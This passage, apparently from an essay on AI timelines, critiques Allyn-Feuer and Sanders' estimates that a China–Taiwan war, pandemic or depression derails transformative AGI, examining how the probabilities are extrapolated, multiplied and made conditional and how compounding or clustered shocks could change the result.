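The war estimate relies on two sources. Six experienced forecasters had given a 14% chance of a China–Taiwan conflict with at least 100 deaths within five years, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders extended to 36% over 15 years. They also took the shares of international relations scholars who predicted a conflict in the coming year, which averaged about 8%, and extended those to 71% over the same period. The second extrapolation is mistaken because a share of respondents is not a probability. The first is more defensible, but a clash that kills 100 people might not close any chip plants.

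They leaned towards about 30% for a Chinese attack and 10% for a global war, then raised the combined figure to 40% because they expect AI progress to make war more likely. They argue that a rival power might attack if it believed another country's AI was about to destroy its exports and military position.

Multiplying the three chances of avoiding derailment gives 0.70 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 60%, so the essay implies a 40% chance that at least one kind of shock derails AI. At a constant rate over 20 years, this is about 23% per decade. That is close to the 22% chance of a delay of more than 12 months at ξ = 0.5, but the two describe different events, because whether a delay makes AI miss the deadline depends on when it was otherwise due. A short delay could be enough for a system due in 2042, but one due in 2032 could be delayed by ten years and still meet the deadline.

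The main objection to multiplying the probabilities is that it treats each shock as either stopping AI development or leaving it unaffected. A war would mostly delay progress, and whether the delay matters depends on how much time is left. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reply that they estimated the chance of a decisive delay, not the chance of a war, and that each probability assumes success at the earlier steps. They expect transformative AGI to arrive near the end of the 20 years if it arrives in that period, and they advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to reduce the derailment estimates substantially.

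That defence makes the estimates consistent with the rest of the essay, but it also means the 70% applies only to forecasts with the same dates. A distribution of delay in months avoids this problem because it does not depend on when anyone expects advanced AI.

The shocks may also overlap. If pandemics and depressions derailed AI only in futures where a war also did, the chance of avoiding all three would be 70%, not 60%. According to the essay, its estimates use conditional probabilities to account for such links. It cites Nate Silver's 2015 forecast as a warning. Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by imagining six stages, each with a 50% chance of survival, but a candidate who had survived five would have been much more likely to survive the sixth.

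The essay's final answer is low mostly because of doubts about algorithms, hardware and costs, not because of the shocks. Setting all three chances to 100% would raise the answer only from 0.4% to about 0.7%.

### What the calculation leaves out

The model estimates only the chance that a single shock causes a long delay, but several moderate delays can add up to one. With ξ = 0 and 0.2 shocks a year, the chance that any single shock causes a delay of more than 12 months is 5%, but the chance that the decade's delays total more than 12 months is about 24%, provided that none of the lost time is recovered. With heavier tails, the gap is smaller because one shock usually accounts for most of the total.

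Shocks can also arrive together because they share a cause. If they always came in pairs but the average number of shocks stayed the same, the chance of a decade with no shock would rise from 14% to 37%, but the decades with shocks would be worse. A war that also caused a blackout and a depression could do more harm than the three events would separately, since companies could neither buy replacement chips nor raise the money for new plants.

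Shocks may become more frequent as governments come to see AI as strategically important. If the frequency climbed steadily from 0.2 to 0.4 a year over the decade, the chance of a delay of more than 12 months at ξ = 0.5 would be 31% rather than 22%. *Taiwan war timelines* suggests that leaders might recognise AI's importance only after a war had begun for other reasons, and could then order attacks on chip plants and data centres. In that case, the severity of shocks would change as well as their frequency. Fear of war could also slow progress without any shock. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders point out that companies might hesitate to build new plants in Taiwan, which would lower the growth rate that the calculation takes as normal.

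A shock might also speed up AI development. The same forum post mentions secret government projects on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a government at war could pay for plants and data centres that no private investor would fund. The distribution excludes this possibility because it contains only delays of a month or more. However, money cannot quickly replace a destroyed chip plant, so the stock of computing power could still fall behind. If the government gave most of the remaining chips to one laboratory, that laboratory might progress faster than it would have in peacetime, even though the calculation would show a long delay.
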